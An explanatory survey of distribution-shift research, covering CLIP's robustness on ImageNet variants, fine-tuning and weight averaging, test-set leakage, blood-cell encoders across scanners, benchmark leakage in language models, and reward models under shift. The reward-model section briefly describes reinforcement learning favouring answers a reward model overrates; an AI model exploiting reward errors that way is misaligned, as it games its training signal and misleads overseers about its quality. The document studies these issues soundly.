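In Dong and colleagues' kitchen experiments, adding training data from a second kitchen helped more than any specialized training method. Large-scale pretraining extends this approach to hundreds of millions of examples from many sources. Developers then apply the pretrained network directly to a task or adapt it with some of the task's own data. On several shifts, this has raised out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy far above what in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts, which few training methods had managed. It is less clear how much of the gain would remain on data unlike anything in the pretraining set.

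### How CLIP learns from captions

Most of the evidence comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its training on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. One of CLIP's two networks, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers. The other, the text encoder, turns a caption into a list of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained the two together to match each caption to its image, in batches of 32,768 pairs.

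Write $u_i$ for the numbers that represent image $i$ and $v_j$ for those that represent caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. The product $u_i\cdot v_j$ measures how similar they are. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].$$

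The loss is low when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images. The temperature $\tau$, which training also adjusts, controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss.

To classify pictures of pets, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses the caption most similar to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task. Suppose there are only these two captions, with similarities of 0.30 for the dog and 0.23 for the cat. Dividing the difference by $\tau=0.07$, the value of $\tau$ at the start of training, gives $0.07/0.07=1$, so CLIP gives the dog a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or 73%.

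ImageNet is not CLIP's training distribution, but researchers still use ImageNet accuracy as the in-distribution score when they calculate CLIP's effective robustness, which is its out-of-distribution accuracy above the line fitted to ImageNet-trained models. They do this to put all the models on the same axis.

### CLIP's scores on the ImageNet variants

The table compares the best zero-shot CLIP model with Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, one of the most accurate ImageNet models of the time. The last column gives results for CLIP after Radford and colleagues froze the image encoder and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet's labelled training images.

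| Test set | Contents | EfficientNet-L2 | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP fitted to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard test photographs | 88.3% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | Repeated collection | 80.2% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 84.9% | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions | 74.7% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ObjectNet | Objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints | 68.5% | 72.3% | 66.2% |
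| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 47.6% | 60.2% | 57.4% |

Zero-shot CLIP was 12 points less accurate than EfficientNet on ImageNet but 14 points more accurate on renditions and 13 on sketches. On ImageNetV2, CLIP's accuracy was 5.7 points above the 64.4% that Recht and colleagues' line predicts from its ImageNet accuracy, and this difference is its effective robustness. Across seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

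Some of this advantage comes from choosing class names to suit each dataset. Two of the seven datasets consist of video frames with broad classes such as "person", which ImageNet lacks. An ImageNet model's prediction counts as "person" if it is "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver", while CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Writing class names for each dataset raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets.

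Fitting a classifier to ImageNet removed most of CLIP's robustness. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNetV2, but average accuracy over the seven shifts fell slightly. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness dropped from +5.7 to +1.3. The loss was gradual. With 16 labelled examples per class, the fitted classifier matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust.

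### Testing the possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which could have made it more robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five of them: the amount of training data, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match images with captions.

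The ImageNet-Captions dataset lets researchers isolate the effect of language. It pairs 463,622 ImageNet training images, which already have class labels, with their original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. The text mentions the correct class for 94% of the images. One network was trained on the captions using CLIP's method, and another on the class labels of the same images. Both fell on roughly the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP model. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had learned from all 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

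In the converse experiment, Fang and colleagues removed the language model but kept the varied images. YFCC-15M is a set of about 15 million Flickr images with captions, and CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues took a network pretrained on the YFCC images alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label.

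| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with images and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels found by text search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, so a network can match CLIP's robustness without a language model. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers train on varied images without paying anyone to label them.

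The other explanations did no better:

- Training on random subsets of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had already found. The amount of data alone is therefore not the cause.
- Over a hundred combinations of class names and caption templates changed CLIP's accuracy considerably. Where effective robustness rose, the increase was no larger than mixing in random guesses would produce.
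- Networks pretrained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training distribution is the main cause. Their experiments clearly show that the training distribution matters, but not that its diversity is the reason. The YFCC images could also help because some of them resemble the test images.

The models in the key experiments were also weak. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out this limitation but agrees that researchers must control for the pretraining data. A later analysis, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), also found no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

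### Why fine-tuning can lower OOD accuracy

Linear probing trains only a new final layer on frozen features. Full fine-tuning also changes all the other layers, and usually gives higher in-distribution accuracy. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two on ten shifts, including several ImageNet variants and FMoW satellite images from new regions. They started from CLIP and another pretrained network.

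| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | about 86% | about 69% |

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a simple linear network. Suppose the correct output is $x_1+x_2$, and pretraining has found the right feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$. The final layer multiplies this feature by a number $v$, which starts at 0 and should be 1. $x_2$ is 0 in all the new training data.

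Linear probing changes only $v$ and reaches the right answer, $v=1$. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together and stops when $v\,b_1=1$, where the training error is zero. With very small steps, this happens at $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. But $b_2$ stays at 1, because $x_2$ is always 0 in the training data and the gradient for $b_2$ is therefore zero. The resulting model predicts $x_1+0.79x_2$. It makes no errors on data like the training data, but where only $x_2$ varies, its predictions are 21% too low.

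The pretrained feature was perfect in this example, and fine-tuning distorted it only because the final layer started with the wrong weights. Doing linear probing first gives the final layer the right weights, so full fine-tuning has little left to change. Kumar and colleagues found that in real networks, this order also changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Stopping fine-tuning early didn't solve the problem.

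Fine-tuning had higher out-of-distribution accuracy than linear probing when the shift was small, as from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, and when the pretrained features were poorer. Zero-shot CLIP lost robustness when Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to ImageNet. Feature distortion can't explain that loss, because they had frozen the features. The loss must come from the classifier, which may rely on patterns particular to ImageNet.

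Weight averaging is another remedy. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced a method called WiSE-FT, which fine-tunes a zero-shot model with weights $\theta_0$ to get new weights $\theta_1$, then mixes the two:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, every weight in the final network is halfway between its values before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy remains high at every point between these two networks, one of which was fine-tuned from the other, whereas averaging unrelated networks usually destroys accuracy. The paper reports better accuracy under shift than ordinary fine-tuning, with high accuracy on data like that used for fine-tuning. Because the result is a single network, it takes no more compute to run than the fine-tuned one.

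Choosing $\alpha$ raises the usual problem of selecting a model without labels from the new domain. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses 0.5 by default and compares other values on the Camelyon tumour images. Language-model developers have since adopted the technique. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late versions of a model to combine the early version's varied answers with the late version's accuracy.

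### Pretraining on the WILDS datasets

Evidence from WILDS is more mixed than that from the ImageNet variants. With standard training, the pretrained ResNet-50 in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* did much better than the 2020 baseline on the tumour data but only matched it on the wildlife camera images. Kumar and colleagues' averages include FMoW, so some of the evidence for linear probing before fine-tuning comes from satellite images.

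Pretraining on web images may help little in specialized fields. On PatchCamelyon, another set of lymph-node patches, a linear classifier on CLIP's features did slightly worse than one on EfficientNet's, and Radford and colleagues describe both results as low. CLIP's advantage also depends on the kind of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models, except under natural shifts.

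### Did the pretraining data contain the test images?

CLIP's 400 million training images from the web could easily include pictures from public test sets, a problem known as test-set leakage. Radford and colleagues searched for near-copies of test images from 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest estimated gain was 0.6 points, on a bird dataset with 12.1% overlap. A copied image may help little if its caption doesn't mention the answer. ObjectNet, where CLIP also did well, had no overlap because its photographs were newer than CLIP's training data.

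A training image can help without being a copy. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined this using LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a copy in LAION-400M, but only 35% of those that had nothing similar in it.

That comparison can't separate the effect of similar images from the possibility that unusual sketches are simply harder, so the researchers retrained CLIP on edited data:

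1. Remove duplicates within LAION, which leaves about 200 million images, and add the ImageNet training set.
2. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in the ImageNet training set.
3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that ImageNet image is.
4. Train CLIP from scratch on the rest.

Removing the images highly similar to the test sketches cut 8.3 million images from CLIP's training set and left it no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet is. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained on ImageNet that match CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so the highly similar images accounted for only about 5 of CLIP's 36-point advantage over them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that other properties of the data must explain most of the gain.

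But the edited data still contained many sketches. If a test image showed a sketch of a dog, step 3 might delete other sketches of dogs but leave sketches of cats, and CLIP could learn from those what sketches look like in general. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in a similarly edited dataset were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art.

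For the 2024 study, they tried to remove the whole visual style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers on most of these labels, and kept only images that the classifiers could label with 98% precision. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP on sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
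|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions was almost halved, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The middle row is a control, because the strict filter also discarded many ambiguous images. Putting back clear renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy. The contrast was even larger after the researchers removed stray photographs from the rendition test sets (17.8% without renditions in training, against 39.6% for the random sample). The contrast was also stable for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, though current pretraining sets are far larger.

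Mayilvahanan and colleagues call CLIP's OOD generalization an illusion. This seems right for renditions but too broad in general. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. LAION may contain many photographs with ObjectNet's odd angles and backgrounds, but nobody has removed those. As the 2023 paper points out, a set like ImageNet-A has no clear style that a classifier could recognize. Natural images also helped somewhat with renditions, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

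A laboratory with a new scanner needs to know whether CLIP can generalize to kinds of images it hasn't trained on, because the scanner's images can't be in any existing dataset. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to classify sketches today. When suitable training images are scarce, CLIP can do worse than a much simpler model. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement reports 88% zero-shot accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a linear model trained on the raw pixels reaches 92.5%.

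### Harder tests for CLIP

At the 2024 CVPR computer-vision conference, Yu and colleagues proposed evaluating models trained from scratch, which rules out contamination from pretraining. This compares domain-generalization methods more fairly, but it can't show what pretraining contributes. The models may also be much weaker than any a developer would use.

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for harder tests of a pretrained model. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets, and scored each dataset by its distance from ImageNet. The fine-tuned model performed worse on more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76. The distance score averages two measures, one based on the images and one on the class names. The correlation was −0.10 for the image measure alone and −0.61 for the class-name measure alone. Much of the difficulty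 may therefore come from unfamiliar classes rather than an unfamiliar visual style, which makes this partly a test of new tasks.

Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget some domains, since retraining it without them would be too expensive. They continued training it on ordinary captioned images while also training it to make its internal features for DomainNet's photographs, drawings and clip art indistinguishable from those for random noise. For comparison, they trained another copy on the captioned images alone.

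| Test set | Original CLIP | Captioned images only | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Average of the 33 other datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Existing methods for robust fine-tuning did significantly worse when they started from the model that had undergone forgetting. Son and colleagues' method, CLIP-DCA, did better than these on the more distant datasets and about the same on the others. But the experiment probably exaggerates the weakness of a model that simply lacks a domain, because a model that has learned to treat drawings as noise differs from one that never trained on them. Accuracy on quick drawings fell to about the level of guessing, and accuracy also fell on datasets that the forgetting procedure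 was not meant to affect.

### Blood cells on different scanners

A medical test avoids some of the uncertainty about web images but has its own leakage problems. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) evaluates 15 image encoders on five types of white blood cell. Some were pretrained on blood cells, some on tissue slides and some on general images.

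Sharma and Tapadiva froze each encoder and fitted a linear classifier to images from one source dataset, Acevedo. They tested it on held-out Acevedo images and on three datasets from other laboratories and equipment. One of these, Raabin, includes photographs taken with a smartphone through a microscope. The table gives macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for five of the encoders and for a small network trained from scratch:

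| Model | Pretraining data | Acevedo (source) | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino | Blood cells, mainly red | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | General images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Phikon | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Images and captions | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |
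| ResNet-18 | None | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.255 | 0.096 |

All 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on the source data and lost 34% to 72% of their score on other data. Pretraining helped on MLL23 and Raabin, where every encoder beat the network trained from scratch, but on Matek that network beat ten of the 15 encoders.

Scores on the source data did not reliably predict which encoder would do best on other datasets. DinoBloom-L ranked first on Acevedo but tenth on MLL23. Sharma and Tapadiva repeated the comparison with each dataset as the source, and the encoder that led on the source data lost its lead in 8 of the 12 pairings. Image size explains part of DinoBloom-L's low rank. Larger images raised its score on MLL23, but it remained behind RedDino and a smaller version of DinoBloom.

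The classifiers were also overconfident on the other datasets. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points on the source data and 35 points on the other datasets. Rescaling the confidence using source data barely narrowed this gap, but using 32 labelled cells from the new dataset reduced it to about 9 points.

Lipton and colleagues' label-shift method, which corrects for a change in the mix of cell types, lowered macro F1 in all 18 combinations of dataset and cell mix that Sharma and Tapadiva tried. The method assumes that each cell type looks the same as before, but a new scanner changes how cells look. Adjusting the features to the new dataset's averages, with equal weight for each predicted cell type, raised macro F1 in all 18 combinations, by 0.059 on average.

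#### Why effective robustness says little here

Effective robustness is measured against a line fitted across models with different in-distribution accuracy, but the models in this study scored almost the same in-distribution. Their source scores spanned a range of 0.017, while their scores on MLL23 ranged from 0.386 to 0.704. The slope of a line fitted to these points is very uncertain, and a model's distance above the line mostly reflects its rank on MLL23.

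Converting the scores to probits would spread them out but also magnify the noise. The source test set has about 3,090 images, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points, which could decide the ranking, is about six images. The same problem will arise wherever models score nearly perfectly on familiar data. Researchers can still report accuracy on each new dataset, but they can't tell whether a model is more robust than its ID accuracy predicts.

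#### Exposure to a scanner

DinoBloom's developers trained it on three of the four datasets (Matek, MLL23 and Raabin), leaving out only Acevedo, so none of those three is a clean test of its robustness. DinoBloom didn't lead on the three datasets it was trained on, but it transferred to Acevedo better than any other encoder did, which suggests that exposure isn't all that matters. Exposure may still have helped, since Acevedo may simply be an easier dataset.

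Sharma and Tapadiva therefore tested exposure directly by fine-tuning DINOv2-S, a general encoder with no special training on blood cells, on labelled Matek images. They then froze the encoder and fitted a new classifier to Acevedo as before. The score rose by 0.281 on Matek (from 0.497 to 0.778) and by about 0.148 on MLL23 (from 0.614 to 0.761), which the encoder had not trained on. The score on Acevedo itself hardly changed (0.987 before and 0.982 after), so testing on the source data alone would not have revealed the gains elsewhere.

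They repeated the experiment with each of the three datasets. These are the gains in macro F1:

| Fine-tuned on | Gain on Matek | Gain on MLL23 | Gain on Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matek | +0.317 | +0.189 | +0.325 |
| MLL23 | +0.278 | +0.246 | +0.198 |
| Raabin | +0.101 | +0.061 | +0.321 |

Matek and MLL23 each gained most from fine-tuning on their own images, but Raabin gained just as much from fine-tuning on Matek as on itself. When the encoder was fine-tuned only on Matek (first row), Raabin gained slightly more than Matek did. Much of the improvement therefore comes from learning about white blood cells in general. Fine-tuning on the other two datasets gave Matek an average gain of 0.19, about 60% of its gain from fine-tuning on its own images. The figure is about 51% for MLL23 and 81% for Raabin.

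The remaining 0.06 to 0.13 is specific to the scanner and dataset, so exposure can make a model look more robust than it would be on an entirely new scanner. But the encoder in this experiment learned from labelled cells, whereas foundation models like DinoBloom usually pretrain without labels, so the size of the effect in their published scores is still unknown.

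## How is distribution shift tested in language models and the classifiers that supervise them?

DinoBloom lists its training datasets, which let outsiders check how exposure affected the results. Most developers of large language models publish no such list. A language model may have been trained on much of the public internet, so outsiders can't tell whether its training data included a test's exact questions, thousands of similar ones or nothing like them, and therefore can't tell whether the test is OOD.

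Researchers mainly use three indirect tests of distribution shift in language models. They fine-tune a model on one known dataset and test it on others, write new questions to match an old test, or test the model on material that dates from after its training.

### Fine-tuning on one dataset and testing on others

When researchers fine-tune a model, they know the distribution it is fine-tuned on, even if the pretraining data are unknown. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to test whether a model that does well on one out-of-distribution test set also does well on others. Their task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" implies "A man is making music" and contradicts "Nobody is playing an instrument".

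They fine-tuned seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI. They then tested each model on the other dataset and six more. All the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on SNLI, averaged over three runs:

| Test set | Contents | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
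|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | Sentences based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General inference | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | Cases in which three simple rules of thumb fail | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Examples that people wrote to fool earlier models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
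| PAWS | Sentences with much the same words but often different meanings | 49.7% | 69.6% |

After fine-tuning on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, both of which are out-of-distribution test sets. A researcher who used only one of them would reach a very different conclusion about whether the model had learned the task than one who used only the other. The choice of test set also affects which model looks more robust, since OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS.

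Because OOD accuracy usually rises with ID accuracy, scores on different test sets tend to rise together. Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know what remained after removing this effect. They measured accuracy at many checkpoints $t$ during fine-tuning and, for each OOD test set $d$, fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores, and the partial correlation between two test sets is the correlation between their residuals:

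$$e_t^d=s_t^d-f^d(s_t^{\text{ID}}),\qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2}=\text{corr}(e^{d_1},e^{d_2}).$$

The residual resembles effective robustness, except that the curve describes checkpoints of one model instead of many models. Suppose the curves predict 75% on MNLI and 60% on HANS for a checkpoint that scores 78% and 57%. Its residuals are +3 and −3 percentage points. If most checkpoints that score above the prediction on MNLI score below it on HANS, the partial correlation is negative.

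Boglioni and colleagues found that performance on the same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and that the correlations didn't become stronger in larger models. They conclude that any claim about a model's out-of-distribution performance needs several test sets.

That advice seems right, but some of the instability is probably noise. OPT 30B scores close to chance on ANLI, WNLI and PAWS, so its residuals there may be mostly noise. The result is also compatible with accuracy on the line, because if ID accuracy explains most of the variation in OOD accuracy, the residuals are small and may have no consistent pattern. The pretraining data could still matter. OLMo2's pretraining data is public, but its size made it too difficult to search, and statistical tests for leaked questions were mostly inconclusive.

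Researchers can also choose OOD tests by their distance from the fine-tuning data. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) groups 44,785 benchmark problems by similarity and fine-tunes models on a single group. The models improved on problems similar to those in that group, but they improved less on more distant problems and got worse on the most distant ones.

### New questions, and old ones that leaked

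Writing new questions for an old test repeats what Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet, and the new questions may likewise be harder than the old ones. Using test material published after a model's training cut-off avoids exact copies if the developer gives an accurate date, but this material can also differ in difficulty, and it stops being new once developers train the next model on it. Neither method guarantees a distribution shift, because a new school maths problem may closely resemble thousands in the training data.

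New questions are still valuable because old ones leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which are language models with little or no training after pretraining. Each model received a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then continued writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test set, with their answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the original and none of it had been in the prompt.

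The table shows the share of questions that leaked from the HumanEval (programming), OpenBookQA (science) and GSM8K (school maths) test sets. The last two columns show the average score over 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
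| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the adjusted score. The adjustment is too harsh in that a model might have solved many leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval is 3.7%, which is surely far below its real ability. But the strict matching rule also misses some leaks. HumanEval+ contains the same programming problems as HumanEval with more thorough checks, yet only 6.1% of it counts as leaked in ERNIE, probably because the reference answers differ. So the adjusted average isn't a reliable lower limit either.

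Leaked test data also distorts measurements of distribution shift. If a model has memorized answers from the familiar test but not the new one, the difference between its scores reflects both the shift and the memorization.

The same problem affects tests that modify old tasks. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an earlier benchmark, DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The scores could have dropped because the models were familiar with the original tasks or because the modified tasks are harder. Testing a model known never to have trained on the originals could separate the two explanations, but such a model would be hard to find.

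### OODBench

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify out-of-distribution (OOD) data for models that handle both images and text, without access to the training data. The photographs came from four public collections, two of everyday scenes and two of streets, in which people had already labelled the objects. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, scored how well each image matched the name of each object in it. An object counted as OOD for a scoring model if its score was below a threshold or if the name of something else scored higher. Such objects tend to be incidental to the scene or look unusual.

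The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. Lin and colleagues put objects flagged by only one scoring model in a simple set and those flagged by both in a hard set. For each object, they asked whether the image contained it and also whether the image did *not* contain it, so that a model couldn't gain by always answering yes. These are the accuracies of five of the ten models tested:

| Model | ID | Simple OOD set | Hard OOD set |
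|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Most models lost 20 to 30 points on the hard set, where guessing would score 50%. Lin and colleagues write that accuracy falls steadily from the in-distribution data to the simple set to the hard set, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard set than on the simple one. Asking models to reason step by step raised accuracy for some and lowered it for others. Gemini's accuracy rose to 73.5% on the hard set, while GPT-4o's fell to 78.1% on the in-distribution data. All ten models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

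It is doubtful that these drops measure distribution shift, because the benchmark, like ImageNet-A, consists of cases that other models found difficult. A half-hidden bicycle at the edge of a photograph may be hard to recognize even if the training data contained many like it. Replacing one or both scoring models changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points in the four models that Lin and colleagues checked. However, all the scoring models learned to match images with text, so they may share weaknesses.

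In *OODBench*, Lin and colleagues offer statistical evidence that open models' training data contained very little material similar to the benchmark's images. For closed models, they treat lower accuracy as evidence that the images are out-of-distribution (OOD). This reasoning is circular if the goal is to measure how much accuracy a model loses on OOD data. *OODBench* is better described as a test of objects that are hard to see or easy to overlook.

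### Reward models and why their inputs change

Language models also judge the output of other language models. A reward model gives a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers in which people or another model have marked the better answer, $y^+$, and the worse one, $y^-$. The reward model then minimizes the average of

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

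where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the better answer scores one point higher, for example, the reward model gives a 73% probability that it is the better one. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, so guessing scores 50%. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model to produce answers with higher rewards.

This training creates its own distribution shift. The reward model learned from answers by earlier models, but the language model's answers change as it trains. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as covariate shift, because the way people would judge any given answer stays the same. More data on the old answers may not help if the reward model can't represent human judgement exactly, because the version that best fits the old answers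 may not be the best for the new ones. Reinforcement learning also favours answers that the reward model overrates, so the reward model's errors matter more than they would on a random sample.

Reward models vary in how much accuracy they lose in this way. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports faster training and better results when the reward model keeps adapting to the language model's current answers. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) examines critics, which estimate the expected reward during training. A conventional critic became less reliable as the language model changed, while one that works by generating text remained more reliable.

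*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) is a counterexample. It calibrated a reward on answers from four other models, froze the reward, and used it to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. It then checked all 25,600 answers from each training run against an answer key. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, so the model showed no sign of learning to produce answers that the reward overrated. But the questions had answers that could be checked against a key, unlike most of what people ask a chatbot.

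### Reward models on new domains

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) introduced the GENIES testbed, an early attempt to measure generalization across many kinds of distribution shift. They fine-tuned reward models on one type of instruction and tested them on another, for 69 pairs of types. Their main model, LLaMA-30B, is now very old.

Some of the transfer was surprisingly good. After training on Python programming, the reward model chose the better answer to 84% of US history questions, which is 87% of the accuracy it could reach with training on history itself. But average accuracy over all 69 shifts was only 66%. Clymer and colleagues also tested choosing the answer to which the language model assigns a higher probability, which needs no fine-tuning. The reward model's choices matched this rule on 70% of the test examples, more often than they matched the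 correct labels. Good answers tend to be probable text, so the strong results on history don't show that the model had learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction.

The difference was clearest on shifts designed to separate the two. When the instruction was to give a wrong answer, for example, the reward models still scored the right one higher. Larger models didn't do better on these shifts, though they did on the others. Clymer and colleagues then chose 15 difficult shifts as a benchmark. Their best method did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six of them. Standard fine-tuning had higher in-distribution accuracy than this method (94% against 86%) but did worse on the new instructions.

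More recent results show that the design of a reward model affects which shifts it can handle. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs built from the same six language models. An explicit reward model adds a final layer that computes a score from the network's internal features. An implicit one has no extra layer, and its score depends on how much training has raised the probability of the answer:

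$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the language model after training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before it and $\beta$ is a constant.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers (ID) | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
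| Maths | New maths answers (ID) | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths answers from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

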